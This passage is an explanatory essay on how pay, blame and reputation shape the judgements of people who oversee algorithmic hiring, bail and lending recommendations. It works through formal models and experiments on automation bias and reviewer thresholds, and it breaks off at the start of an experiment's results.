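# Human oversight of algorithm-assisted selection decisions and the effect of incentives on judgement

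## What reviewers decide and what they stand to gain or lose

Employers, universities, banks, courts and welfare offices regularly have to choose between people, for example when deciding who gets a job, a university place, a loan or release before trial. Many of them now use an algorithm to estimate how each person is likely to turn out, then leave the final decision to an employee or official. This is a form of human oversight, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and step in when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They measure its success by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems.

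How well a reviewer oversees decisions depends partly on the incentives the job creates. Gaube and colleagues say oversight needs motivation as well as time, resources and clear responsibilities, and they warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) uses four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the system and the case), self-control and fitting intentions. Pay, career and fear of blame mostly affect intentions. A reviewer with full authority, good information and a clear head can still make a poor decision if a better one would hurt their pay or career or expose them to blame.

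### Scores and recommendations

An imaginary manager hires supervisors for a chain of warehouses. Software reads each application and returns a score, say 0.70, which is its estimate of the chance that the applicant would be doing the job well a year from now. Next to the score the manager sees a recommendation, either "hire" or "reject", which depends on a cut-off that somebody chose. An applicant who scores 0.70 is a "hire" if the cut-off is 0.6 but a "reject" if it is 0.8.

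Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes a recommendation as a "normative mapping from predictions to actions". Her example is Kentucky, where courts used a checklist to give each arrested person up to 24 points for the risk of rearrest or of failing to appear in court. In 2011 the state legislature recommended release without a cash payment for everyone who scored below 14. Albright estimates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. The scores don't determine which cut-off to use, and the legislature chose the higher one because it wanted fewer people in jail.

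Albright describes a range of four arrangements. In the first, the manager has no algorithm and decides from the application and the interview. In the second, she also sees a score. In the third, she sees a score and a recommendation, which she may override. In the fourth, a binding rule determines the outcome and there is no reviewer. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that the two extremes get most of the scrutiny, though the arrangements between them are common where the stakes are high. A study that compares an algorithm with an unaided human covers only the extremes, so the manager's employer can learn rather little from it about what she will do with a score and a recommendation.

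### Two errors, unequally visible

The manager can hire somebody who turns out to be unsuitable, which is a wrong acceptance, or turn away somebody who would have done well, which is a wrong rejection.

Wrong acceptances are easier to notice than wrong rejections. If a new supervisor misses shifts or loses stock, everybody knows who signed the offer. When a firm wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant goes elsewhere and the firm has no record of the good work they would have done. McKay points out the same imbalance in lending and bail, where a bank sees which borrowers default and a court sees which defendants fail to appear, but neither can observe what the people it refused would have done. A rejected applicant may excel at a competitor, but somebody has to go looking to find that out, and one such case proves little about the manager's judgement in general.

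This also means the firm can't reliably check on the manager by grading her on how well her hires perform, because she can earn an excellent record by rejecting every candidate she has doubts about.

The errors harm different people. A wrong rejection can badly hurt the person judged, most plainly in the bail case. McKay writes that even a few days in jail can make somebody lose a job, and that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty, which raises the chance of a conviction. She describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Nobody can say whether that was an error, because nobody saw what he would have done if released. Wrong acceptances can hurt the person judged too. The unsuitable supervisor may have left a job that suited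 him, and the borrower who defaults still has the debt.

A wrong acceptance costs the organisation wages, training and a second search, while a wrong rejection loses it the work a good employee would have done. These losses may be similar in size, but the consequences for the reviewer rarely are. In Albright's formal model of a bail judge, reputational blowback is the only harm a judge can suffer. A judge who demands money bail suffers none if the defendant offends anyway, because the harshness now looks justified, while a judge who was lenient in the same case suffers a lot. The model is deliberately simplified, and real judges presumably mind jailing harmless people, but it does describe the pressure towards harshness.

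### The threshold rule

A little algebra shows what the pressure does to decisions. Let *p* be the chance that an applicant is suitable, given everything the manager knows, the score included. Let *A* be the cost of a wrong acceptance and *R* the cost of a wrong rejection. If she hires, she errs with probability 1 − *p*, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*)*A*. If she refuses, her expected cost is *pR*. Hiring is the cheaper choice when

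(1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*, which rearranges to *p* > *A*/(*A* + *R*).

The fraction on the right is the threshold: how sure she must be that somebody is suitable before she accepts them.

Suppose a bad hire and a missed good hire each cost the firm $20,000. The firm then does best by hiring applicants whose chance of doing well is above 0.5. Now suppose that a bad hire harms the manager four times as much as a missed good one, through reprimands and lost standing. Her own threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, so she turns away applicants between 0.5 and 0.8 whom the firm would be better off hiring. For an applicant at 0.70, the expected cost to the firm is $6,000 if she hires and $14,000 if she refuses. If she refuses a hundred such applicants, she spares the firm about thirty bad supervisors but loses it about seventy good ones.

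Unequal visibility of mistakes is enough to cause this, even if the manager is neither timid nor prejudiced and her boss doesn't regard a bad hire as the worse mistake. If the boss would be equally angry about a bad hire and a missed good candidate, but finds out about every bad hire and only one in four missed good candidates, the manager's expected penalty is four times as large for a bad hire. Her threshold is then again 0.8.

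A bonus for each post filled by the end of the quarter can instead push her towards approving candidates, because a refusal may lose her the bonus. If she loses three times as much by refusing a suitable candidate as by approving an unsuitable one, her threshold drops to 0.25 and the firm gets too many unsuitable supervisors.

Albright's own rule for judges differs from the formula above in one respect: her judge incurs a loss for everybody detained, including those who would have offended, because nobody can tell whether a particular detention was a mistake. If harsh bail always led to detention and that loss were a quarter of the loss from misconduct after a lenient decision, her judge would want to be at least 75 per cent sure of good behaviour before releasing anybody, compared with 80 per cent under that formula. Under both rules, a smaller loss from visible mistakes leads to more acceptances.

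The rule applies most directly where the reviewer controls how many people to accept. Albright contrasts bail, where judges choose the rate, with housing for homeless people in the United States, where officials rank applicants by need and allocate a fixed supply of housing in that order. A manager with one vacancy and forty applicants is closer to the housing case because she takes whoever looks best. Her threshold matters only when she considers leaving the post empty.

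### Threshold and discernment

A reviewer's threshold reflects their willingness to report an error, but they also need discernment, the ability to tell a sound recommendation from a faulty one. This distinction comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made on noisy evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who check the output of algorithms. They separate sensitivity, which is how well a person detects errors, from response bias, which is the person's tendency to report an error at a given level of evidence. They count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, so someone must choose a standard of fairness before reviewers can identify unfair outputs.

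Suppose the software recommends hiring 100 applicants and is wrong about 20 of them. The manager overrides 10 of the 20 faulty recommendations and 8 of the 80 sound ones. Then one of her hires goes badly wrong and her boss is furious. In the next batch of 100, with the same mix, she overrides 16 of the 20 faulty recommendations. She may have become better at spotting errors, or only more suspicious of every recommendation. If her discernment has not changed, the theory predicts that she now also overrides about 26 of the 80 sound recommendations, so the firm avoids six more bad hires than before but loses about 18 more good applicants. If she has started phoning referees and learns something from the calls, she might catch the same 16 and still override only 8 sound recommendations. The firm cannot tell the two cases apart because it sees only the bad hires.

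*H* is the share of faulty recommendations the manager overrides, *F* is the share of sound ones she overrides, and *z* converts a share into a distance along a bell curve. Discernment is *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). It is about 1.3 for the manager before the scare and for the suspicious manager after it, and about 2.1 for the one who telephones. Response bias is −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. The scare lowers it from 0.6 to −0.2, which means she needs less evidence before she objects. Her threshold for hiring affects response bias differently for each recommendation, because a manager who wants to be 80 per cent sure before hiring will object readily to "hire" and hardly ever to "reject".

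In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from a system that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. In all three conditions that included a recommendation, people wanted less evidence before they answered yes. Benk and Miller found no significant difference between the conditions in sensitivity or overall accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the effect of the recommendations. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but knowledge made no difference to how much evidence they wanted. Each person completed only twenty word puzzles, and the experiment may have failed to detect a change in sensitivity.

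*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides an estimate of how good discernment ordinarily is. It pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to laypeople's predictions of rearrest. When the algorithm contradicted a person's first answer and was right, people switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time, but they mostly kept their own answer in both cases. By the formula above, these rates give a discernment of about 0.4. The datasets come from studies published between 2019 and 2024, some of which used quite simple algorithms, and only the rearrest data resemble a selection decision.

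Pay or blame can change a reviewer's threshold or their discernment, so it matters which one changed in any finding about these incentives. Thresholds change easily, because an observer can adjust them to the payoffs of different outcomes, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains in its summary of the theory. Improving discernment usually takes effort, information or skill. This difference also limits what laboratory studies can show. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, non-experts in a simulated medical task reacted alike to different types of AI error. The paper suggests that they may have weighed false alarms and misses equally, whereas physicians weigh them differently when real patients bear the consequences. Such an experiment can still measure discernment, but it only shows the threshold people use when they have nothing at stake.

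### The reviewer's incentives

Paying the manager for accuracy looks like the incentive most likely to help, since it gives her a reason to read more closely, but much depends on how the firm measures accuracy. If it uses the performance of the people she hired, the bonus in effect penalizes wrong acceptances, and she can earn it by raising her hiring threshold without reading more closely.

The two kinds of volume target affect reviewers' decisions differently. A target for posts filled lowers the threshold for hiring. A target for files closed per day cuts the time for each file without favouring hiring or refusal, and the quickest way to close a file is to accept the recommendation without scrutiny.

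The manager's promotion prospects and reputation are also at stake. Economists use the term "career concerns" when people make decisions based partly on what present or future employers will infer about their ability. These concerns could encourage the manager to override the software or discourage her from doing so, because an override that turns out well makes her look perceptive, while one that turns out badly makes her look worse than if she had followed the software.

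The blame and liability a reviewer faces depend on the recommendation. Albright cites the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for his removal after a man given low bail went on to commit a lethal crime. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not fit the risk assessment. She also quotes a school therapist who could hardly imagine letting a person go once the software had marked that person as high risk. Following a recommendation reduces a reviewer's personal loss from an error, because some of the blame goes to whoever set the recommendation. In the manager's case, suppose that a "hire" on the screen halves her loss from a bad hire, from four times the loss from a missed good one to twice, while overriding a "reject" raises it to nine times. Her threshold is then 0.67 under "hire" and 0.9 under "reject". If she puts an applicant at 0.70 in both cases, she accepts the applicant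 under "hire" and refuses under "reject". Albright's estimates from Kentucky's bail records are consistent with such an effect.

Workload is more a constraint than a motive, but it limits how carefully the manager can check recommendations. The manager can check each one against the file when there are ten applications a day, but when there are two hundred, every careful check leaves less time for other applicants.

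### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Research has identified two much-cited tendencies in how people use algorithmic advice. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* presents them as opposing reactions that make human overseers fallible.

Automation bias means following an algorithm's output when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. The term comes from research on cockpit automation by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues, in work with NASA. In one study that Skitka describes in *Automation*, students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right. The aid's instructions contradicted the gauges six times, and the students followed them 3.92 times on average. They also missed 2.44 of the six events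 that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. Over the whole session, however, students with the aid did better, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the bias affects experts as well as novices, and training and instructions do not prevent it. Attention is central to the bias, which is one reason to take workload seriously.

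Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term for people's preference for a human forecaster over a statistical model that forecasts better. In three of the paper's five studies, participants used data on real business school applicants to forecast how well each had done. They then chose whether their own bonus, up to $10, would depend on a human's forecasts or the model's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less willing to tie their bonus to it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake.

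Both names suggest a fault in the reviewer's thinking, and sometimes there is one, as with the students, who had no career to protect when they ignored their gauges. But a manager who sees that a "reject" is mistaken, and lets it stand because an override would expose her, produces the same record as one who never looked at the file. A warning about automation bias might help the manager who did not look. The other already knows that the recommendation is wrong, so the consequences she faces for saying so would have to change.

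## Formal models of effort, blame and reputation

Economists have modelled three of the reviewer's motives separately: saving effort, avoiding blame and looking skilled. In the main versions of these models everyone is rational, so bad decisions result from the effort of checking, the consequences the reviewer faces for an error and what her boss can see.

### Effort

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents the simplest model of effort, built to predict how recruiters would behave in an experiment. Each applicant is either suitable or unsuitable. A machine gives the reviewer a score *s* between 0 and 1 for each applicant, and *a* measures the machine's precision. Suitable applicants' scores follow the density *as*ᵃ⁻¹, and unsuitable applicants' scores follow *a*(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹. At *a* = 1, both densities are flat and the score carries no information. As *a* rises, suitable applicants'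 scores cluster near 1 and unsuitable applicants' scores near 0.

The reviewer can decide on the score alone, or she can pay a cost *C* to check the file, which always reveals the truth. A correct decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one is worth nothing, whichever kind of error it is. If half the applicants are suitable, Bayes' rule gives the chance that somebody with score *s* is suitable:

*p* = *s*ᵃ⁻¹ / (*s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹).

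If she relies on the score alone, she is right with probability *p* if she hires the candidate and 1 − *p* if she refuses. A check is worth 1 − *C* whatever the score. So she checks when *p* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, and otherwise follows the score.

Let *C* be 0.1. At *a* = 2, *p* happens to equal *s*, and she checks every score between 0.1 and 0.9. At *a* = 3 a score of 0.75 is already enough to make her 90 per cent sure, so she checks only between 0.25 and 0.75. Working the model through for several levels of precision gives these figures:

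| Precision *a* | Machine's own accuracy | Files checked | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 99.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 41% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 10% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.3% | 99.97% |

Out of 1,000 applicants, the reviewer with the weaker machine (*a* = 2) leaves 200 files unchecked and gets 10 of them wrong. With the better machine (*a* = 3), she leaves 594 unchecked and gets about 16 wrong. The error rate in the unchecked files roughly halves, from 5 per cent to 2.6 per cent, but she leaves about three times as many unchecked. The machine has to be about 95 per cent accurate on its own before she and the machine together do as well as they did with the machine that was 75 per cent accurate.

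In the top row, a useless machine produces perfect decisions because the reviewer checks everything and her checks never fail. Dell'Acqua says that he assumed perfect checking to keep the mathematics simple, and that with fallible checks the curve would look like a J instead of a U. He is right, but fallible checks also make the effect much smaller. If a check gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time and still costs 0.1, the reviewer checks only when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8, and raising *a* from 2 to 3 lifts joint accuracy from 90.0 per cent to 93.7. The dip comes earlier and is shallower, with accuracy falling from 90 per cent with a useless machine to about 89.5 per cent with one that is right 68 per cent of the time, then rising. For a firm whose reviewers are good but fallible, a better machine therefore poses much less risk than the model with perfect checks suggests.

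Checking less also saves the reviewer effort. In the perfect-checking version, her combined loss from errors and checking falls from 0.09 per file at *a* = 2 to 0.056 at *a* = 3, so she is better off with the better machine. If the firm's loss also includes her checking effort, the upgrade leaves the firm worse off only when an error harms it more than seven times as much as it harms her. That may well be true of a judge or a welfare officer, whose mistakes mostly harm other people.

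Dell'Acqua's second result concerns algorithm aversion. A reviewer who underrates the machine checks more files, and if her checks are perfect, the extra ones can only improve accuracy. If *a* is 3 but the reviewer believes it is 2, she checks 73 per cent of files instead of 41, and joint accuracy rises from 98.4 per cent to 99.9. Dell'Acqua points out that assuming perfect checks excludes the obvious counterexample, a reviewer who underrates the machine and relies instead on her own, worse judgement.

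*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) sets out a model without infallible checks. The person either accepts the AI's advice, which is right with probability *P*(AI), or works the case out alone and is right with probability *P*(H). A correct decision earns a reward, an incorrect one brings a penalty, and working alone costs effort. Comparing the two payoffs, she works alone only if

*P*(H) − *P*(AI) > effort cost / (reward + penalty).

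If a reviewer earns $1 for a correct decision, loses $1 for a wrong one and values the effort of deciding for herself at 20 cents, she must be at least ten percentage points more accurate than the AI for that effort to be worthwhile. A reviewer who would be right 85 per cent of the time therefore accepts advice that is right 80 per cent of the time. Doubling both the reward and the penalty halves the required gap to five points, which leaves her indifferent between accepting the advice and deciding for herself. The paper's remedy is a bonus for deciding independently, which directly offsets the effort.

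There is some evidence that people ration effort as these models assume. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also found that people gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information, so a model of reduced effort alone would not fully explain people's behaviour. The best policy in the paper's analysis automates the confident cases, gives people the uncertain ones and shows them the AI's prediction. However, showing the prediction added almost nothing to the gain from automating the confident cases.

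Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon have argued that paying workers for accuracy becomes harder as machines improve, a problem that Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the machine errs with some small probability, and the worker's effort determines how many of its errors she catches. Effort affects her accuracy only on files the machine got wrong, so the rarer those files are, the less a payment for accuracy rewards her effort.

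In one of their examples, a worker who catches a share *e* of the machine's errors bears a personal cost of *e*²/2 dollars per file. If she earns *R* dollars for each correct file and the machine errs with probability *m*, her best choice is *e* = *mR*. To get her to catch half the errors, the firm must pay $5 per correct file when the machine errs one time in ten, and $50 when it errs one time in a hundred. Payments based on spot checks or agreement with colleagues have the same problem, because they also reward observed accuracy. Yin and colleagues show that under any such payment rule, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows without limit as errors become rare, although a well-designed rule may slow this growth.

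Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors. The firm deliberately shows a wrong output on a small share of files whose right answers it knows, and pays the worker a bonus for each one she catches. If one file in ten has a planted error and the bonus is $5, she again catches half of all errors, however reliable the machine is, and the bonuses average 25 cents per file. This only works if she can't recognise the planted files, which Yin and colleagues treat as an open practical question. Their scheme is also meant for data labelling, where somebody can establish the right answer. An employer rarely knows the right answer for applicants it rejected, so it would struggle to plant a mistaken "reject".

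### Blame

Albright's bail model does not include effort. A judge compares her expected personal loss from demanding money bail with her expected loss from releasing the defendant without it, and chooses the option with the smaller loss. The expected loss from money bail is the probability that the defendant stays in jail multiplied by the judge's loss from having detained somebody. The expected loss from release is the probability of misconduct multiplied by her loss from misconduct after a lenient decision.

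Suppose a defendant has a 0.2 chance of misconduct and would have a 0.5 chance of staying in jail if the judge required money bail. The judge's loss is 1 if he is detained and 4 if he commits misconduct after release. Money bail then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and release has an expected loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so she requires bail. If the legislature recommends release, she can point to the recommendation if the defendant offends, which reduces her loss from misconduct to 2. The expected loss from release falls to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so she releases the same defendant. She previously released only people whose chance of misconduct was below 12.5 per cent, but the recommendation raises that limit to 25 per cent.

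This reduction in the personal consequences of an error is blame cover. Albright cites reporting from New York City, where judges during a period of bail reform routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A judge who says this is publicly shifting the blame before anything goes wrong.

The rival explanation is that recommendations give judges information, so a judge who sees "release" may conclude that the defendant is safer than she had thought. Kentucky offers a way to distinguish the two explanations because judges there could already hear whether a defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high before the legislature attached recommendations to those levels in 2011. If recommendations only gave information, adding one to a risk level the judge already knew should have changed nothing. If they make a mistake less harmful to the judge,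 judges should have released more low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and treated high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, as before.

The model can't fully identify the judge's motives. Her decision depends only on the ratio between the embarrassment of detaining somebody and the embarrassment of releasing him, so a recommendation that doubled the first would have the same effect as one that halved the second. A judge who gave no thought to blame but felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes would also release more people.

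McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse the problem more generally. Their reviewer chooses between a safe action, such as refusing an applicant, and a risky one, such as hiring. She has information the machine lacks, such as how the interview went, and the machine uses data she has never seen. She and the organisation agree on how bad each error is, except that she suffers an extra loss, which the organisation does not, if she goes against the recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

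In the notation used earlier for the warehouse manager, *A* is the cost of a wrong acceptance and *R* the cost of a wrong rejection, so that she hires when the chance of suitability exceeds *A*/(*A* + *R*). Let *D* be the extra loss from a bad hire made against "reject". Her threshold under "reject" becomes

(*A* + *D*) / (*A* + *D* + *R*).

With *A* and *R* both 1 and *D* equal to 2, her threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. She may also face an extra loss for rejecting somebody when the recommendation is "hire", which would lower her threshold in that case. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this second effect to be the weaker one in many institutions, because wrong rejections are rarely discovered.

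Their main result is that the extra loss makes her follow recommendations more often and worsens the organisation's decisions, because she stops acting on what she alone knows. The damage is greatest in hard cases. If the evidence leaves her certain, she runs no risk of being wrong, so the extra loss doesn't affect her.

They illustrate this with a deliberately artificial example. The manager sees one risk number between 0 and 1, and the machine receives another, independent of hers. The applicant is unsuitable exactly when the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The machine recommends "reject" when its number is above 0.5. If hiring an unsuitable applicant and rejecting a suitable one are equally bad for the manager, she makes 250 errors per 1,000 applicants without the machine, and 125 if she receives its recommendation and is not afraid to override it. If hiring an unsuitable applicant against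 a "reject" recommendation is three times as bad for her as any other error, she makes about 141.

The total number of errors rises by only 16, but there is a larger change in who bears them. Among the 500 applicants marked "reject", wrong acceptances fall from 31 to 8 and wrong rejections rise from 31 to 70. A firm that sees only its bad hires would conclude that the manager had improved greatly.

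Even a manager too frightened ever to override "reject" makes 188 errors here, fewer than the 250 she makes alone. This result depends on the assumption that the machine has as much information as she does. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that any recommendation can be worse than none when the machine has much less information than the reviewer and the penalty for deviating is large enough.

McLaughlin and Spiess first consider a machine that can only issue "hire" or "reject", and find that it should normally issue the feared recommendation less often than it otherwise would. In the example, the best cut-off for "reject" moves from 0.5 to about 0.56, which prevents fewer than two errors per thousand. Letting the machine give no recommendation in uncertain cases helps far more. If it gives none for roughly the middle third of cases, the frightened manager's errors drop from 139 to 89. Most of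 that gain is unrelated to fear, because the lack of a recommendation is a third message, from which she can infer that the case is borderline. A fearless manager's errors would also drop, from 125 to 83.

When the reviewer can see the full score, an explicit recommendation adds no information and, in this model, can only distort her decision, so McLaughlin and Spiess would leave it out. If she still reads a high score as an implied recommendation to refuse, they suggest withholding scores close to the cut-off. A score just above the cut-off is weak evidence about what to do, yet she faces the full penalty if she goes against it and is wrong. Hiding such scores loses information, so it would only do harm if she did not fear the penalty. When she does fear it, hiding a narrow band of scores does more good than harm, provided that nobody blames her for a bad decision made while the score was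 hidden.

By this reasoning, Kentucky was wrong to add recommendations to the risk levels that judges already had. But the reasoning rests on the assumption that the reviewer weighs the two errors as the organisation does until a recommendation changes how she weighs them. The Kentucky legislature plainly didn't think that of its judges. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that when the reviewer initially weighs the errors differently from the organisation, her reluctance to deviate from the recommendation can improve decisions. Whether protection from blame is a defect or a useful tool therefore depends on whether her original threshold or the designer's cut-off was closer to the right one.

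The extra loss can come from institutions. A doctor whose patient comes to harm has more to justify if she departed from accepted practice, and a hiring manager can more easily defend hiring someone who disappoints if every assessment was favourable. But McLaughlin and Spiess show that the same behaviour also follows from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. A reviewer who treats the recommended action as her reference point will feel an error more keenly if she made it by going against the recommendation than by following it, even if nobody else ever finds out. Promising not to punish her would do little to reduce this extra loss.

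They also consider a burden that comes with every override, right or wrong, such as a form to fill in or an awkward conversation. In the main model, a manager who is certain that a "reject" is mistaken overrides it, because she has no fear of being proved wrong. With the added burden, she lets the mistake stand if the burden is at least as great as what she would suffer from a wrong rejection.

### Reputation

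The reviewers in the models of effort and blame rely too much on the algorithm. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, explains why a rational person might rely on it too little. In his model, a worker forecasts which of two equally likely outcomes will happen. The worker could be the warehouse manager, forecasting whether an applicant will do well. She is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and she knows which, but her boss doesn't. The algorithm is more accurate than an unskilled manager and less accurate than a skilled one. The boss sees both forecasts and later learns the outcome. The manager cares only about whether the boss thinks she is skilled.

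Without an algorithm, a manager would report her honest opinion, because she could look skilled only by being right. With one, the firm would do best if skilled managers reported their own opinions and unskilled managers repeated the algorithm's output, but Weitzner shows that this arrangement can't last.

Suppose the unskilled manager is right 60 per cent of the time, the algorithm 70 per cent and the skilled manager 80 per cent. Under the efficient arrangement, when the algorithm is right, all unskilled managers and 80 per cent of skilled ones agree with it, so a manager who followed it and was right is skilled with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or about 0.44. When the algorithm is wrong, all unskilled managers and 20 per cent of skilled ones follow it, so a manager who followed it and was wrong is skilled with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or about 0.17. Only skilled managers override, so anyone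 who overrides must be skilled, even if the override turns out badly. Every unskilled manager would therefore want to override too.

As unskilled managers start to override, an override proves less. The process stops when an unskilled manager who disagrees with the algorithm gains equally from following it and from backing her own opinion. Weitzner proves that there is exactly one such equilibrium in which the manager's forecasts still carry information about her skill. Skilled managers always report their own opinion. Unskilled managers never contradict an algorithm that agrees with them, and when it disagrees they follow it some of the time. Solving his equation for these accuracies, they follow it in only about 11 per cent of disagreements. The boss's estimate of the chance that a manager is skilled changes as follows:

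| What the boss sees | Efficient use | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, was right | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Followed, was wrong | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Overrode, was right | 1 | 0.60 |
| Overrode, was wrong | 1 | 0.36 |

Overriding still looks better than following, whether the forecast proves right or wrong. The unskilled manager holds back because she has only a 39 per cent chance of being right when she disagrees with the algorithm.

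The firm gains very little from the algorithm. Managers would be right 70 per cent of the time on average without it and 75 per cent if they used it efficiently, but in equilibrium they are right 70.6 per cent of the time. Their accuracy can even fall below the algorithm's own. In one of Weitzner's examples, with accuracies of 55, 60 and 62 per cent, managers are right 58.5 per cent of the time, when they would have been right 60 per cent of the time by copying the algorithm.

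Unskilled managers override the algorithm more when it is less accurate, even though it is still more accurate than they are. Overriding a less accurate algorithm is less likely to be a mistake. Skilled managers also disagree with it more often, so overriding it makes an unskilled manager look more like a skilled one.

All of this depends on the boss being able to compare the two forecasts. If only the manager could see the algorithm's output, the boss couldn't detect an override, and an unskilled manager would follow the algorithm because it would make her more accurate. Weitzner doubts that firms could keep to such an arrangement, since the people who maintain the algorithm need to see its output, and the firm would be tempted to look later to find out who is skilled. Making the manager commit to a forecast before she sees the algorithm's is no better, because unskilled managers would lose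 the benefit of the algorithm. A guaranteed long-term wage would remove an unskilled manager's motive to override, but it would tend to attract unskilled applicants, and skilled employees could leave for a better offer.

Several of the assumptions fit selection decisions poorly. In Weitzner's model, the boss learns the outcome even when the manager rejects a candidate, which seldom happens in a real firm. A manager who wants to seem discerning might therefore prefer to override "hire" recommendations, because the firm won't find out if she was wrong. Weitzner doesn't analyse that case, but he does say that the effect he models should be small where a person makes many decisions, because the firm soon learns how good she is. That suggests it matters more for somebody who fills four senior posts a year than for a recruiter who screens thousands of applications. If the algorithm is more accurate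 than even the skilled managers, the firm has no reason to want anyone to override it.

The model also assumes that people admire independence from the algorithm because skilled people have more grounds for it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) notes that image concerns could in principle either discourage or encourage reliance on AI. Heavy reliance might suggest poor judgement or a lack of effort, but it might also suggest adaptability and skill with technology. In an office that values the new software, a manager who keeps overriding it could look out of date.

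### What happens when scrutiny rises

Imagine that the warehouse firm installs a log, open to the manager's boss, of every recommendation, every decision and how each hire turned out.

In the effort model, the log affects her decisions if it increases her loss from an error. Doubling that loss has the same effect as halving the effort of a check. With *a* = 3, it raises the share of files she checks from 41 to 53 per cent and reduces her errors from about 16 per thousand to between 6 and 7, so here scrutiny improves her discernment. But the log records outcomes only for the people she hires. If it doubles only her loss from wrong acceptances, she will still refuse without checking anyone whose chance of being suitable is below 10 per cent. She will want to be 95 per cent sure, instead of 90, before she hires without checking, so the extra checks all go to people she was inclined to hire.

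The blame model predicts fewer overrides. In McLaughlin and Spiess's example, if the log makes a bad hire against a "reject" recommendation three times as bad for her as before, the number of "reject" recommendations she overrides halves, from 125 per thousand applicants to about 62.

The reputation model predicts more overrides when the boss can see the algorithm's output. With the accuracies used above, if the boss cannot see the output, only skilled managers override the algorithm, and they do so in 19 per cent of all cases. When the log shows the boss both forecasts, unskilled managers also override the algorithm, and the figure rises to 39 per cent.

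Counting overrides before and after the log was introduced would show which motive was stronger. The outcomes of those overrides would give a further clue, because the models also predict different changes in override quality. A frightened manager overrides only when she is very sure, so the people she hires against a "reject" should do better than before. In the example, the share who prove suitable rises from 75 per cent to 87.5. A manager who overrides for show does so on weak evidence, and the share of correct overrides falls from 63 per cent to 51. A firm can check the outcomes for people hired against a "reject", but not for people refused against a "hire".

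The same manager may feel both pressures, and which is stronger will depend a good deal on who reads the log and when. If an auditor reads it only after a hire has failed, any override they find will be one that preceded a failure, so the manager is safest following the recommendation. A boss who reads it every quarter to decide whom to promote will notice a manager who has never disagreed with the software, and may doubt that her judgement adds anything.

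## Experiments that vary pay, accountability and stakes

At the imaginary warehouse firm, the log lets the manager's boss see each recommendation next to the manager's decision. In the experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, David Almog, an economist at Northwestern University, tested how this kind of visibility affects people's use of AI.

### Visibility to an employer

In July 2025 Almog hired 450 freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, for a half-hour job that paid $10. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear or oven. After the worker's first answer on each image, the screen showed a recommendation from an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time. A worker who had chosen something else could keep that answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told the workers that he would invite 30 per cent of them back at double the pay, and that an HR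 specialist's assessment would guide his choice.

The three conditions differed in what the specialist knew. In the private condition, the specialist saw only each worker's final accuracy. In the public condition, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. In the third condition, the specialist saw the same information as in the public one, but Almog told the workers that he had also assured the specialist of their strong record on Upwork. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge them on how accurate they would be in another session of the same task with AI help. A worker who believed this had no reason to switch less often in public than in private.

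They did switch less. The two public conditions gave nearly identical results, so Almog pooled them:

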